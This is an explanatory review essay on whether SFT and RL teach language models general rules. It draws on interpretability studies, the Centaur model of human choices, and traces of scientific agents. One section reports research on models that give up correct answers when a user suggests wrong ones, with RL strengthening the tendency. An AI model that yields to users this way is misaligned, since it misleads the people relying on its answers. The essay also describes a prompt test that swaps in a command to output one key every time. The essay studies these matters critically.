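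A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may not know that pseudo-labelling needs many unlabelled images, may have missed how few the hospital has, or may know both facts and fail to connect them. After collecting the proposals, the testers could ask in a separate prompt how many unlabelled scans the hospital has and whether pseudo-labelling would work with so few. If the model proposed pseudo-labelling but answers both questions correctly, its problem is similar to that of the language models that knew Newton's law but did not apply it to the unlabelled forces. Training on problems where the usual method fails might fix this, but training on more papers that explain pseudo-labelling probably would not.

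## Evidence from inside the model

Behavioural tests can miss cases that nobody thought to include, so researchers also look at how a language model computes its answers. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations, which later layers use. Researchers try to read information from these numbers, then change them to see whether the output changes.

### Reading activations and changing them

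Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on activations from the language model Llama3-8B as it completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". From the 16th layer onwards, the probes could predict the answer with high accuracy from the activations at the last token.

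A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. In the example of the hospital with 60 unlabelled scans, a probe could probably recover the number 60 because it is in the prompt, even if the number had no effect on the proposed method.

Researchers have to intervene in a model to find out what information it uses. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some activations from one run into the other. Nikankin and colleagues copied the activations of one component from "21 + 17 =" into the run on "226 − 68 =", then measured how much the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose. In the hospital example, researchers could copy in activations from a version of the prompt with 20,000 unlabelled scans. If the model then switched to pseudo-labelling, its choice would depend on the information they had copied.

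A property that predicts a model's behaviour may have little effect on it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. A model's confidence in its original answer partly predicted whether it would give in. But when the researchers changed the activations to make models more confident, in 13 settings that kept accuracy high, the models did not reliably give in less often.

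Interventions can also mislead. The altered activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces, and a worse answer then shows only that the intervention disrupted the network. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of a random change of the same size.

### A network that learned a general algorithm

A small network that adds modulo 113 is one of the best-understood examples of a network that has learned a rule. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

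The final network adds two numbers, a and b, in four steps:

1. It turns each number into sines and cosines, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), at five frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. This places the numbers around a circle.
2. It combines them to get the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
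4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies and chooses the c with the highest total.

Take 100 + 20, where the answer is 7 because 120 − 113 = 7. For c = 7, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency. All five cosines are then 1, and they add up to 5. For c = 8 they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. (The real network gives the frequencies slightly different weights.)

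Nanda and colleagues first found these waves by examining the weights and activations, then tested them by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except these five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful to the predictions.

They also tracked how much the network relied on the algorithm during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised the training pairs. The algorithm then formed gradually, up to about pass 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs stayed low during this time and rose only in the last phase, as the network lost what it had memorised. A behavioural test at pass 9,000 would therefore not have detected the algorithm, even though it was almost complete.

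As in the example of 100 papers that fit two rules, the network already fitted its training pairs, so the loss did little to change it. Weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights, moved the network from memorising to the algorithm, because the algorithm needed smaller weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the network did not generalise. But weight decay does not necessarily favour the right rule. "Labels are scarce, so use pseudo-labelling" is simpler than a rule that also depends on the number of unlabelled images, so weight decay might favour the shortcut.

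Networks trained on modular addition do not all find the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms.

### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic less elegantly. Nikankin and colleagues examined four of them, with between 6 and 70 billion parameters, and found no single algorithm for adding or subtracting. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, did most of the work of producing the answer. (A neuron here is a single number in the activations.)

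A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to simple patterns. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. For "226 − 68", many such neurons each slightly raise the probability of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

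Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that matched it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced accuracy less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because other patterns still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several patterns that matched the same problem reduced accuracy much more.

Problems the model got wrong matched slightly more of the neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer less support in total, so the mistakes did not come from a lack of relevant patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public copies from different stages of training, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest stage where the model was good at arithmetic. The model did not switch to them from another method or later replace them with a general algorithm.

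This mechanism lies between memorising answers and applying a general rule. It can solve problems the model has never seen, but not reliably. A model that proposes research methods might work similarly. Scarce labels, medical images and a small budget might each add support for pseudo-labelling, and a shortage of unlabelled scans might reduce that support without outweighing it.

The results for larger models are mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found much the same mechanism in Llama3-70B as in the smaller models. They cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that pretrained language models fine-tuned on addition used waves like those in the small network. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as part of a larger collection of heuristics, so the two findings may be compatible. They tested only numbers up to about 1,000 and required an immediate answer. A model that writes out a long addition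 digit by digit could follow a general procedure in its text even if it computes each step with heuristics.

### Features that change under SFT and RL

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, April 2026) compares the internals of models trained with SFT and RL. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, making one pass through the data with each method. SFT used correct solutions with reasoning traces, written by a larger model. RL used GRPO and rewarded only correct final answers. The RL models scored higher than the SFT models on all eight tests, including five outside mathematics.

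To compare the models, Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder, a separate network that learns to describe the activations of several models with one shared list of features. For text x, it approximates the activations of model i as

activations⁽ⁱ⁾ ≈ Σₖ fₖ(x) dₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ + a constant

Here fₖ(x) is the strength of feature k, which is the same for all the models, and dₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of numbers that the feature contributes in model i. They then scored how specific each feature is to a tuned model:

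specificity = size of dₖ in the tuned model / (size in the base model + size in the tuned model)

A feature of equal size in both models scores 0.5, and one that exists only in the tuned model scores 1.

Most features scored close to 0.5 under both methods. SFT also produced many features above 0.8 and some near 1, while other features almost disappeared from the model. RL produced few features at either extreme. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together showed the same pattern. A repeat with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also showed more specialised features after SFT.

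Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most specific features at five points in training. Under SFT, many of the top features appeared early and stayed at the top. Under RL, the top features changed almost completely from one point to the next until late in training.

#### Switching features off and turning them up

To find features that help RL models on new tasks, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. On each of the five general tests, they looked for features that were more active in the RL model just before it answered. They kept only those that stood out on all five tests, which left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

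They then set these features to zero in the RL models and to a fixed high value in the base models. The table shows the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points. They did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Test | RL 4B, off | RL 7B, off | Base 4B, up | Base 7B, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
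| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these features cause the RL models to generalise, and that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

These effects are hard to interpret because Shi and colleagues selected only questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On a test with four options, such as OpenBookQA, switching wrong answers to another option at random would make a third of them right. On PIQA, which has only two options, it would make all of them right. Many of the gains are no larger than random switching would produce. Shi and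 colleagues report no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to the features they tested.

They also do not report how the interventions affected the other questions. The 7-billion-parameter RL model scored slightly lower than its base model on CommonsenseQA as a whole (76.1% against 77.6%), so the selected questions show only where it improved.

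Even if the features cause the improvement, they need not represent a rule. Features that help with questions about medicine, physics and everyday life cannot contain the specific reasons for all the answers. They might make the model more likely to use what it knows, or better at choosing one of the listed options.

#### Other explanations for the difference

The SFT models were trained to copy another model's long traces, at a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL models'. Either difference could explain why SFT changed more features, so the comparison does not isolate the training objective, although Shi and colleagues say it does.

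The crosscoder can also exaggerate differences between the models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines crosscoders that, like Shi and colleagues', use a penalty to keep the number of active features low. If a feature is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink it to zero there, so that it looks new. The crosscoder can also use different features to describe the same information in each model. In a comparison of two versions of Gemma 2 2B, one or both problems affected most of the features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned version. Shi and colleagues used the same method for SFT and RL, so the difference between the two is more trustworthy than the number of "new" features, but the penalty could still have made a moderate difference look large.

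The results over time are even less certain. Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each of the five points in training. They warn that feature 2026 in one crosscoder may not match feature 2026 in another, but they do not explain how they matched features across the points. The overlap under RL may also be low simply because RL changes few features by much, so tiny differences determine which 50 rank highest.

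Shi and colleagues examined only the middle layer and did not intervene on the SFT models. They also did not test whether SFT's specialised features contain memorised patterns, or whether removing those features would improve performance on new tasks.

### Building mechanisms or strengthening them

If the base model already has an ability, fine-tuning may only need to make it stronger or easier to trigger. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found an example in a task that lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks what is in one of them. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82%.

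In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads accounted for the whole ability. (An attention head moves information from one token to another, and a circuit is a set of components that together perform a task.) The heads find the position of the right object in the list, pass it on and fetch the object. In the two arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone scored 73% and 72%. The fine-tuned models also used about 100 extra heads for the same steps. When Prakash and colleagues copied the output of a fine-tuned model's object-fetching heads into Llama-7B, Llama-7B did as well as the fine-tuned model.

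*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports the same pattern in a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. Fine-tuning strengthened the existing components and added others that duplicated them, but introduced no new mechanism.

The models in both studies were already fairly good at the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose mathematical tasks that their base models did badly. Fine-tuning kept most of the same components but changed the connections between them two to three times as much as the components themselves. They conclude that new circuits had formed, but they did not work out what these circuits compute, so they could implement a general method or another set of heuristics.

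#### Following the prompt against a habit

To take the hospital's 60 scans into account, a model has to let a fact in the prompt override a familiar association. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a passage contradicts something the model has memorised, as a passage placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome would. Before any further training, they measured the average difference in activations between cases where the model followed the passage and cases where it followed its memory. They then trained copies of the model in nine ways.

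The untrained model followed the passage in 56% of the cases where it clearly chose one or the other. SFT that included such conflicts raised this to 62%, and DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it to 65%. Five versions of GRPO reached only 56% to 60%. Most of their rewards did not directly favour following the passage, and on 61% of the training questions all the rollouts in a group earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those questions.

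The gains from SFT and DPO seemed to depend on what the untrained model already had. Seven of the eight most important attention heads were the same as in the untrained model. When Gupta and Gupta subtracted the original difference in activations from the SFT model, 27% of its answers followed the passage, compared with 67% when they subtracted a random change of the same size. The altered models also gave more unclear answers, so some of the damage was less specific. In a Llama model trained with DPO, the subtraction lowered the score by 20 points at layer 15 but only 2 points at layer 21, so a failed intervention may mean only that researchers chose the wrong layer.

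Training can strengthen a shortcut in the same way. Gupta and colleagues studied models that give in to suggestions and found that the attention heads responsible already existed in the base models. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant's answers, none containing a misleading suggestion, was enough to make the model give in when used as a chatbot. The final RL stage then increased the effect of suggestions in 12 of 13 comparisons, even though it rewarded correct answers. In two of the models, copying the attention patterns in six middle layers between the pre-RL and post-RL versions moved each version's behaviour 61% to 73% of the way towards the other's. RL can therefore make a model reason worse while preserving its existing mechanisms, if one of those mechanisms is a shortcut.

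### Models trained on science

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) came closest to studying a science-trained model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer scientific questions, first with SFT and then with RL, and looked for the attention heads it used for chemistry. The original model used 297 of its 576 heads. After SFT, the model used 265 heads, including 52% of the original 297. After RL, it used 296, including 68% of the original 297.

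They suggest that RL forgets less because it preserves more of the original circuit. But each of these circuits contains about half of all the heads, so they would overlap a great deal by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The SFT result is barely above chance, which could mean that SFT reorganised the model almost completely or that the search finds a different circuit each time. Running the search twice on the same model would help to tell which. RL started from the SFT model, so if the figures are right, RL restored some of what SFT had displaced.

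The main results identify which attention heads matter but not what they compute, so they do not show whether the model answers from a molecule's properties or from familiar wording in the question.

The studies of models that propose research methods report outputs, scores and probabilities, but no interventions on activations. Such experiments would be harder than those on arithmetic, because a proposal can run to hundreds of tokens and nobody knows in advance what computation should lead to it. Researchers could start by changing the model's internal representation of the number of scans and testing whether this changes the probability of "pseudo-labelling" at the point where the model names its method. They could run the test on the base model, after SFT and after RL.

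## Studies of how models reason, not only what they answer

Intervening on activations works best when researchers know what computation to look for, which they don't for most scientific work. They can still study the steps a model takes, such as what information it gathers, whether it tests an idea before settling on it, and what it does after a failure. Psychologists have long studied people this way, and some of the most detailed evidence about language models comes from a model that imitates people in psychology experiments.

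### Centaur, a model of human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. In one experiment, the text records which of two slot machines the person chose in each round and how many points they got. They then used SFT to train Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice, computing the loss only on the choices.

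Centaur is designed to imitate people. It might do this by using the rules of a game and the payouts so far, as people do, or it might only copy habits such as repeating the last choice.

Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of training and tested Centaur on those people's choices. Its average loss was 0.44, which means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%. Llama before fine-tuning had an average loss of 0.58 (about 56%), and cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular tasks had an average loss of 0.56 (about 57%).

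They also tried three kinds of experiment that the training data did not include. The table gives the average loss, so lower numbers are better.

| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The first experiment replaced the spaceships in the training data with flying carpets. The second used three machines, while the training data had games with two machines or more than three. Centaur cannot have memorised these sessions, so SFT on human choices taught it something that carried over to new versions of the tasks.

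The third result is weaker. The questions came from Law School Admission Test material, which normally offers five answers per question. Giving five answers equal probability produces a loss of ln 5, about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's. If the experiment kept all five answers, fine-tuning may have helped mainly by making Llama less confident in poor predictions.

The 2024 preprint of the same work, *Centaur*, also examined nearly 4 million response times. People usually take longer when they are torn between options. A statistical model that used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for 58% of the variation in response times, compared with 40% for one that used Llama's. This evidence goes beyond the choices themselves, but any system that can identify close choices could predict that people will hesitate over them.

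### Removing the task from the prompt

People's earlier choices often predict their later ones. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models even when the prompt described no task. On other tasks, it did poorly once they removed the earlier choices. They suspect that Centaur relies on a person's past choices and makes too little use of information about the task.

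Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of these tasks, people press I to plant a tree or J to reject it, and learn which trees grow well in which garden. There were three changes:

- **No instructions.** The prompt kept only the record of what the person saw and did.
- **Choices only.** The prompt kept only the keys the person had pressed.
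- **Misleading instructions.** A command to output J every time, whatever the rest of the text said, replaced the real instructions.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or misleading ones, and on two of the tasks when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

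The result with misleading instructions is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the choices recorded below them in the prompt came from a real person who had never seen the instructions. Someone who has already pressed I several times is clearly not following an instruction to press J, so a good predictor of that person's next choice should ignore the instruction. A fairer test would be to put the instruction before a session with no recorded choices.

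All three changes also made Centaur's predictions significantly worse on every task, so Centaur had been using some of what the changes removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute made a similar point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but added that the results were still enough to "shift the burden of proof" to Centaur's defenders.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data, then removed parts of the prompt in 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' predictive ability survived:

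R = (ln k − loss with parts removed) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the loss from guessing. With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If the loss rises from 0.45 to 0.49 when the instructions are missing, R is 0.20 / 0.24, or about 0.8.

Without the instructions, R averaged 0.84 across eight models and 27 experiments. It fell to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and won with phrases such as "some points", and to −0.26 when little more than the choices was left. Past choices were enough in some experiments, including two that Xie and Zhu had used, but not in general.

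A negative R means that the models did worse than guessing. A model that only lacked information could still guess, so some of the drop probably came from the unfamiliar wording. The tests also used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, not Centaur itself. The results still make it unlikely that models trained this way usually ignore the task.

Oh and Gobet's results on new experiments qualify the case for SFT. In the experiments used for training, all 14 of their fine-tuned models predicted new participants better than the best model without fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. In 18 experiments not used for training, only three of the 14 did. Larger models did clearly better on these new experiments, although size had made little difference on the familiar ones. As in Ren and colleagues' work on mathematics, generalisation depended heavily on the starting model.

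### Predicting a choice and making one

Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a player chooses machine 1 for 55 rounds, then switches to machine 2 for the remaining 45 because the payouts have changed. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, missing only the switch, but a program that played by this rule would never leave machine 1.

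*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on both predicting a player's choices and playing the game itself. In one game, machine 1 paid out 80% of the time and machine 2 paid out 20% of the time, until the two swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated player's choices better than Llama did. But when the models played the game themselves, Centaur adapted less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

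They also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur, which had not trained on this test, made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A researcher needs the flexibility this test measures to give up pseudo-labelling when it stops working.

The evidence on a third game is contradictory. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this pattern, while Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored about as much as people and earned similar rewards (54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people). Players who explore at different times can earn similar rewards, but the two studies' findings on exploration itself also seem to conflict.

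Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks basic human limits. According to a 2025 news story in *Science*, they found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. Centaur's training data included a digit memory test, so it may have learned how people respond in such a test without acquiring the memory limit that explains their responses.

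In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that the method would work on almost any regular data. For example, it could fit data from imaginary people who remember long lists better than short ones, which no serious theory of memory allows. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) show that other language models can come close to Centaur's fit on one well-known task without training on it, if the prompt includes information about the task's structure. If different systems fit people's choices about equally well, a good fit is little evidence that any of them works as people do.

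*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) goes further and argues that Centaur has only one task, because in all 160 experiments it reads the beginning of a story and continues it. This is true if the task is described that broadly, but Centaur could still use different computations for different stories.

#### The Centaur team's response

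Critics told The New York Times (2025) that predicting the mind is not the same as understanding it. Binz partly agreed, conceding that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory. Live Science asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's findings but received no reply before it published its article.

In a later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the team (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) assembled a larger collection of experiments, with more than 208,000 participants. Fine-tuning had improved Centaur's predictions on tasks it had not trained on by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The effect is modest, but it would be hard to explain if Centaur had learned only the quirks of its training experiments.

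The same study found that other kinds of post-training made language models worse at predicting people. Fit fell by an average of 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions and 0.14 after training to reason. Binz and colleagues suggest that training to reason removes human biases the base model had captured, because it rewards correct answers. A model can therefore become better at reasoning while becoming less like a person, so its resemblance to people is a poor measure of whether it has learned scientific logic.

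### How people and models go about a task

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour during a task as well as the final score. Three of the four researchers work at the company Proof of Human, and two also worked on Centaur.

Researchers gave 30 short tasks testing memory, perception, planning and decision-making to 97 people and to agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To study how participants approached each task, they used measures from the psychological literature. In a card game, for example, they recorded how often a player stayed with a deck after a win, left it after a loss, or tried different decks.

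Rmus and colleagues trained a classifier to tell people from agents on 13 tasks where the two scored about equally well. They then compared random pairs of sessions, one human and one agent, where guessing would pick out the human session 50% of the time. The classifier ranked the human session as more human in 55% of pairs when it used only the scores, and in 88% when it used the measures of process.

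#### Training on choices or on measures of process

Centaur accepts only text, so Rmus and colleagues used three tasks that are easy to write as text: the card game known as the Iowa Gambling Task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and a task in which players pay to uncover information before deciding. They also fine-tuned five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways.

The first was ordinary SFT on people's choices in a task. The second added a penalty for differing from people on the measures of process:

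L = loss on choices + λ Σₖ wₖ ((fₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here fₖ is the model's value for measure k, μₖ and σₖ are the human mean and standard deviation, and λ and wₖ set the weights. Suppose people repeat their last choice half the time, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model does so 30% of the time. This measure then adds (−0.2 / 0.2)² = 1 to the sum, before weighting.

The table shows how far each model was from people, in standard deviations averaged over the measures and tasks. It also shows how often a classifier classified the model's sessions as human. The fine-tuning results are averages over the five model sizes.

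| Model | Distance from people | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | at most 20% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | at most 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | at most 20% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| SFT on choices | 0.40 | 42% |
| SFT on choices and process | 0.22 | 66% |

The models given ordinary SFT were much closer to people than the three general-purpose agents were, but they were also different models to begin with, so SFT may not account for the whole difference. The smallest model allows a more direct comparison. Its distance from people was 0.86 before fine-tuning, 0.62 after SFT on choices and 0.06 after SFT on choices and process. SFT on choices closed a little over a quarter of the gap, while SFT on both, which trained the model directly on the measures, closed nearly all of it.

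Most of that success was limited to the measures in the penalty and the task used in training. When Rmus and colleagues judged the models on measures left out of the penalty, the classifier classified 39% of sessions as human after SFT on choices and process, and 34% after SFT on choices alone. On a task not used in training, the figures were 20% and 17%, and the distances from people rose to 0.66 and 0.62.

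A model can thus learn to show the signs of a process without learning anything it can use on another task. MoRI and CoGTRL carry a similar risk because their rewards also favour particular features of a trace. Centaur's broader training seems to have helped, although it included data from the Iowa Gambling Task, which was part of the comparison.

These measures are statistics about a model's actions, so they are not direct evidence about its mechanisms. The study shows that SFT on one task transfers poorly, but it did not test whether RL would do better.

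### Scientific agents and their use of evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents on scientific problems more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Some tasks mainly required carrying out a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra or working out the layout of a hidden circuit.

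The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Much stronger models have since come out, so the results are from an earlier generation.

#### Labelling the steps

Ríos-García and colleagues selected a balanced sample of reasoning traces and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment. Claude then linked related steps, for instance marking that a piece of evidence contradicted a hypothesis.

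Suppose an agent has to identify a metal in a solution. It adds chloride and sees a white solid (evidence), so it suspects silver (hypothesis). It adds ammonia, which should dissolve silver chloride (test), but the solid remains (contradicting evidence). It then drops silver and considers lead (update). It heats the mixture, sees the solid dissolve as lead chloride would, and answers "lead" (commitment). If it had answered "silver" after the ammonia test, a reader could see from the links that it had ignored the result.

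They then searched the linked steps for good and bad patterns:

- In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered evidence and did not use it.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it.
- In 71%, it never updated a belief.
- In 26%, it revised a belief after evidence had refuted it.
- In 7%, it used several independent tests to check one hypothesis.

The 68% figure is the share of traces in which agents ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence they ignored. Longer traces give an agent more chances to ignore something. If an agent gathers ten results per trace and has a 10% chance of ignoring each one, about 65% of its traces will contain at least one ignored result.

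The 26% figure needs similar care, because an agent that starts with the right hypothesis has nothing to revise. The share of refuted hypotheses that agents gave up would be more useful. Ríos-García and colleagues compare the agents with ideals of scientific method, so it would also help to know how often chemists revise their beliefs on the same tasks.

They argue that the agents did not adapt their reasoning to the problem. But the agents left evidence unused less often where evidence mattered more, in 60% of traces for tasks that required hypotheses compared with 82% for procedural tasks. That 60% is still high for the harder tasks, where 63% of traces also contained an untested hypothesis.

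The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 traces, human experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time and with the labelling model 95.7% of the time. One concern is that the labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models studied, and its own writing may have been easier for it to interpret.

#### Starting from a partly finished run

Ríos-García and colleagues also had agents continue from part of an earlier run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. The earlier run had either succeeded or failed, and the agents received either its first one or two steps or nearly all of it.

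The agents succeeded more often on procedural tasks when they received just one or two steps from a successful run. On tasks that required hypotheses and on planning chemical syntheses, they improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run.

According to the paper's abstract, the poor reasoning patterns persisted even with this help. But the experiment's results are success rates, which do not show how the agents reasoned after taking over. These rates also have a simple explanation. The first steps of identifying a molecule may be routine requests for spectra, which reveal little about how to interpret them, while a run one step from the end already contains most of the interpretation.

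The agents were also inconsistent. On the two hardest chemistry tasks, their chance of succeeding in all of four to six attempts fell below 5%. An agent can score this low and still succeed in about half of its attempts, because even a 55% success rate gives only a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

#### Causes and newer models

In a statistical analysis, a model's score on separate reasoning questions accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The software around the model, which formats prompts and runs tools, accounted for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore say that the problem lies in the "base model" and that training should target reasoning itself. By "base model" they mean the finished language model without the surrounding software, not a model before fine-tuning. They did not compare models at different stages of training, so their results do not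 show whether SFT, RL or earlier training caused the problem.

They have released their tasks and tools for testing other models. Higher success rates alone would not show that the models of late 2026 reason better, since an agent can reach the right answer while ignoring evidence. Someone would also have to label the new models' traces in the same way.

### Whether written steps reveal the process

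All the percentages for scientific agents describe what the agents wrote. Ríos-García and colleagues analysed only runs in which the agent wrote out its reasoning between tool calls. The maze experiments showed that a model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer.

The mismatch could bias the results in either direction. An agent might use the fact that the solid did not dissolve to choose its next test but never mention it, and the evidence would be labeled as unused. Another agent might write that it now doubts the silver hypothesis but continue as it would have anyway, and this would be labeled as an update.

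Changing the evidence would be a stronger test. Researchers could stop a run just after the ammonia test, change the result from "the solid remains" to "the solid dissolves", and let the agent continue many times from each version. If it answered "silver" equally often from both, it was not using the result, whatever it wrote. For the hospital with 60 unlabelled scans, they could change the outcome of a small pseudo-labelling trial and see whether the agent still recommended the method.

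Rmus and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring actions instead of explanations. But actions can also be ambiguous. A player who switches to another deck of cards after a loss may be reacting to the loss or following a plan to try every deck.

### New proofs as evidence

A new mathematical proof provides a different kind of evidence, because people can check it without knowing how a model reached it. For example, a computer proof checker could verify every step of a model's solution to a problem that had been open for decades.

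No paper in the model's training data could have contained a correct solution to this problem, so the model cannot have recalled the proof as the usual method for a familiar problem. A learned correlation between contexts and methods can help the model choose which techniques to try, but it cannot ensure that every step of a new argument is valid.

If most experts had expected the opposite answer, repeating the prevailing opinion would not explain the result either.

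A new proof can still contain familiar parts, because the model may have adapted a construction that mathematicians had already used on a related problem. That would not make the proof mere imitation, since people often make discoveries by combining known techniques in new ways. But we can infer little about how new each step was from the novelty of the whole proof.

Success also depends on how many attempts a model makes and how well someone can check them. A model with unreliable judgement could propose thousands of arguments, nearly all of them wrong, and a proof checker could find the one that works. The proof would be as valid as one from a mathematician who saw early on why the idea should work, but the process would be very different. Proposed research methods can rarely be checked this way, because testing each one may take an experiment.

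#### Which stage of training deserves the credit

Such a proof does not show whether SFT, RL or earlier training gave the model this ability. To find out, researchers would need to compare copies of the same model from before and after each stage, giving each copy the same tools and number of attempts.

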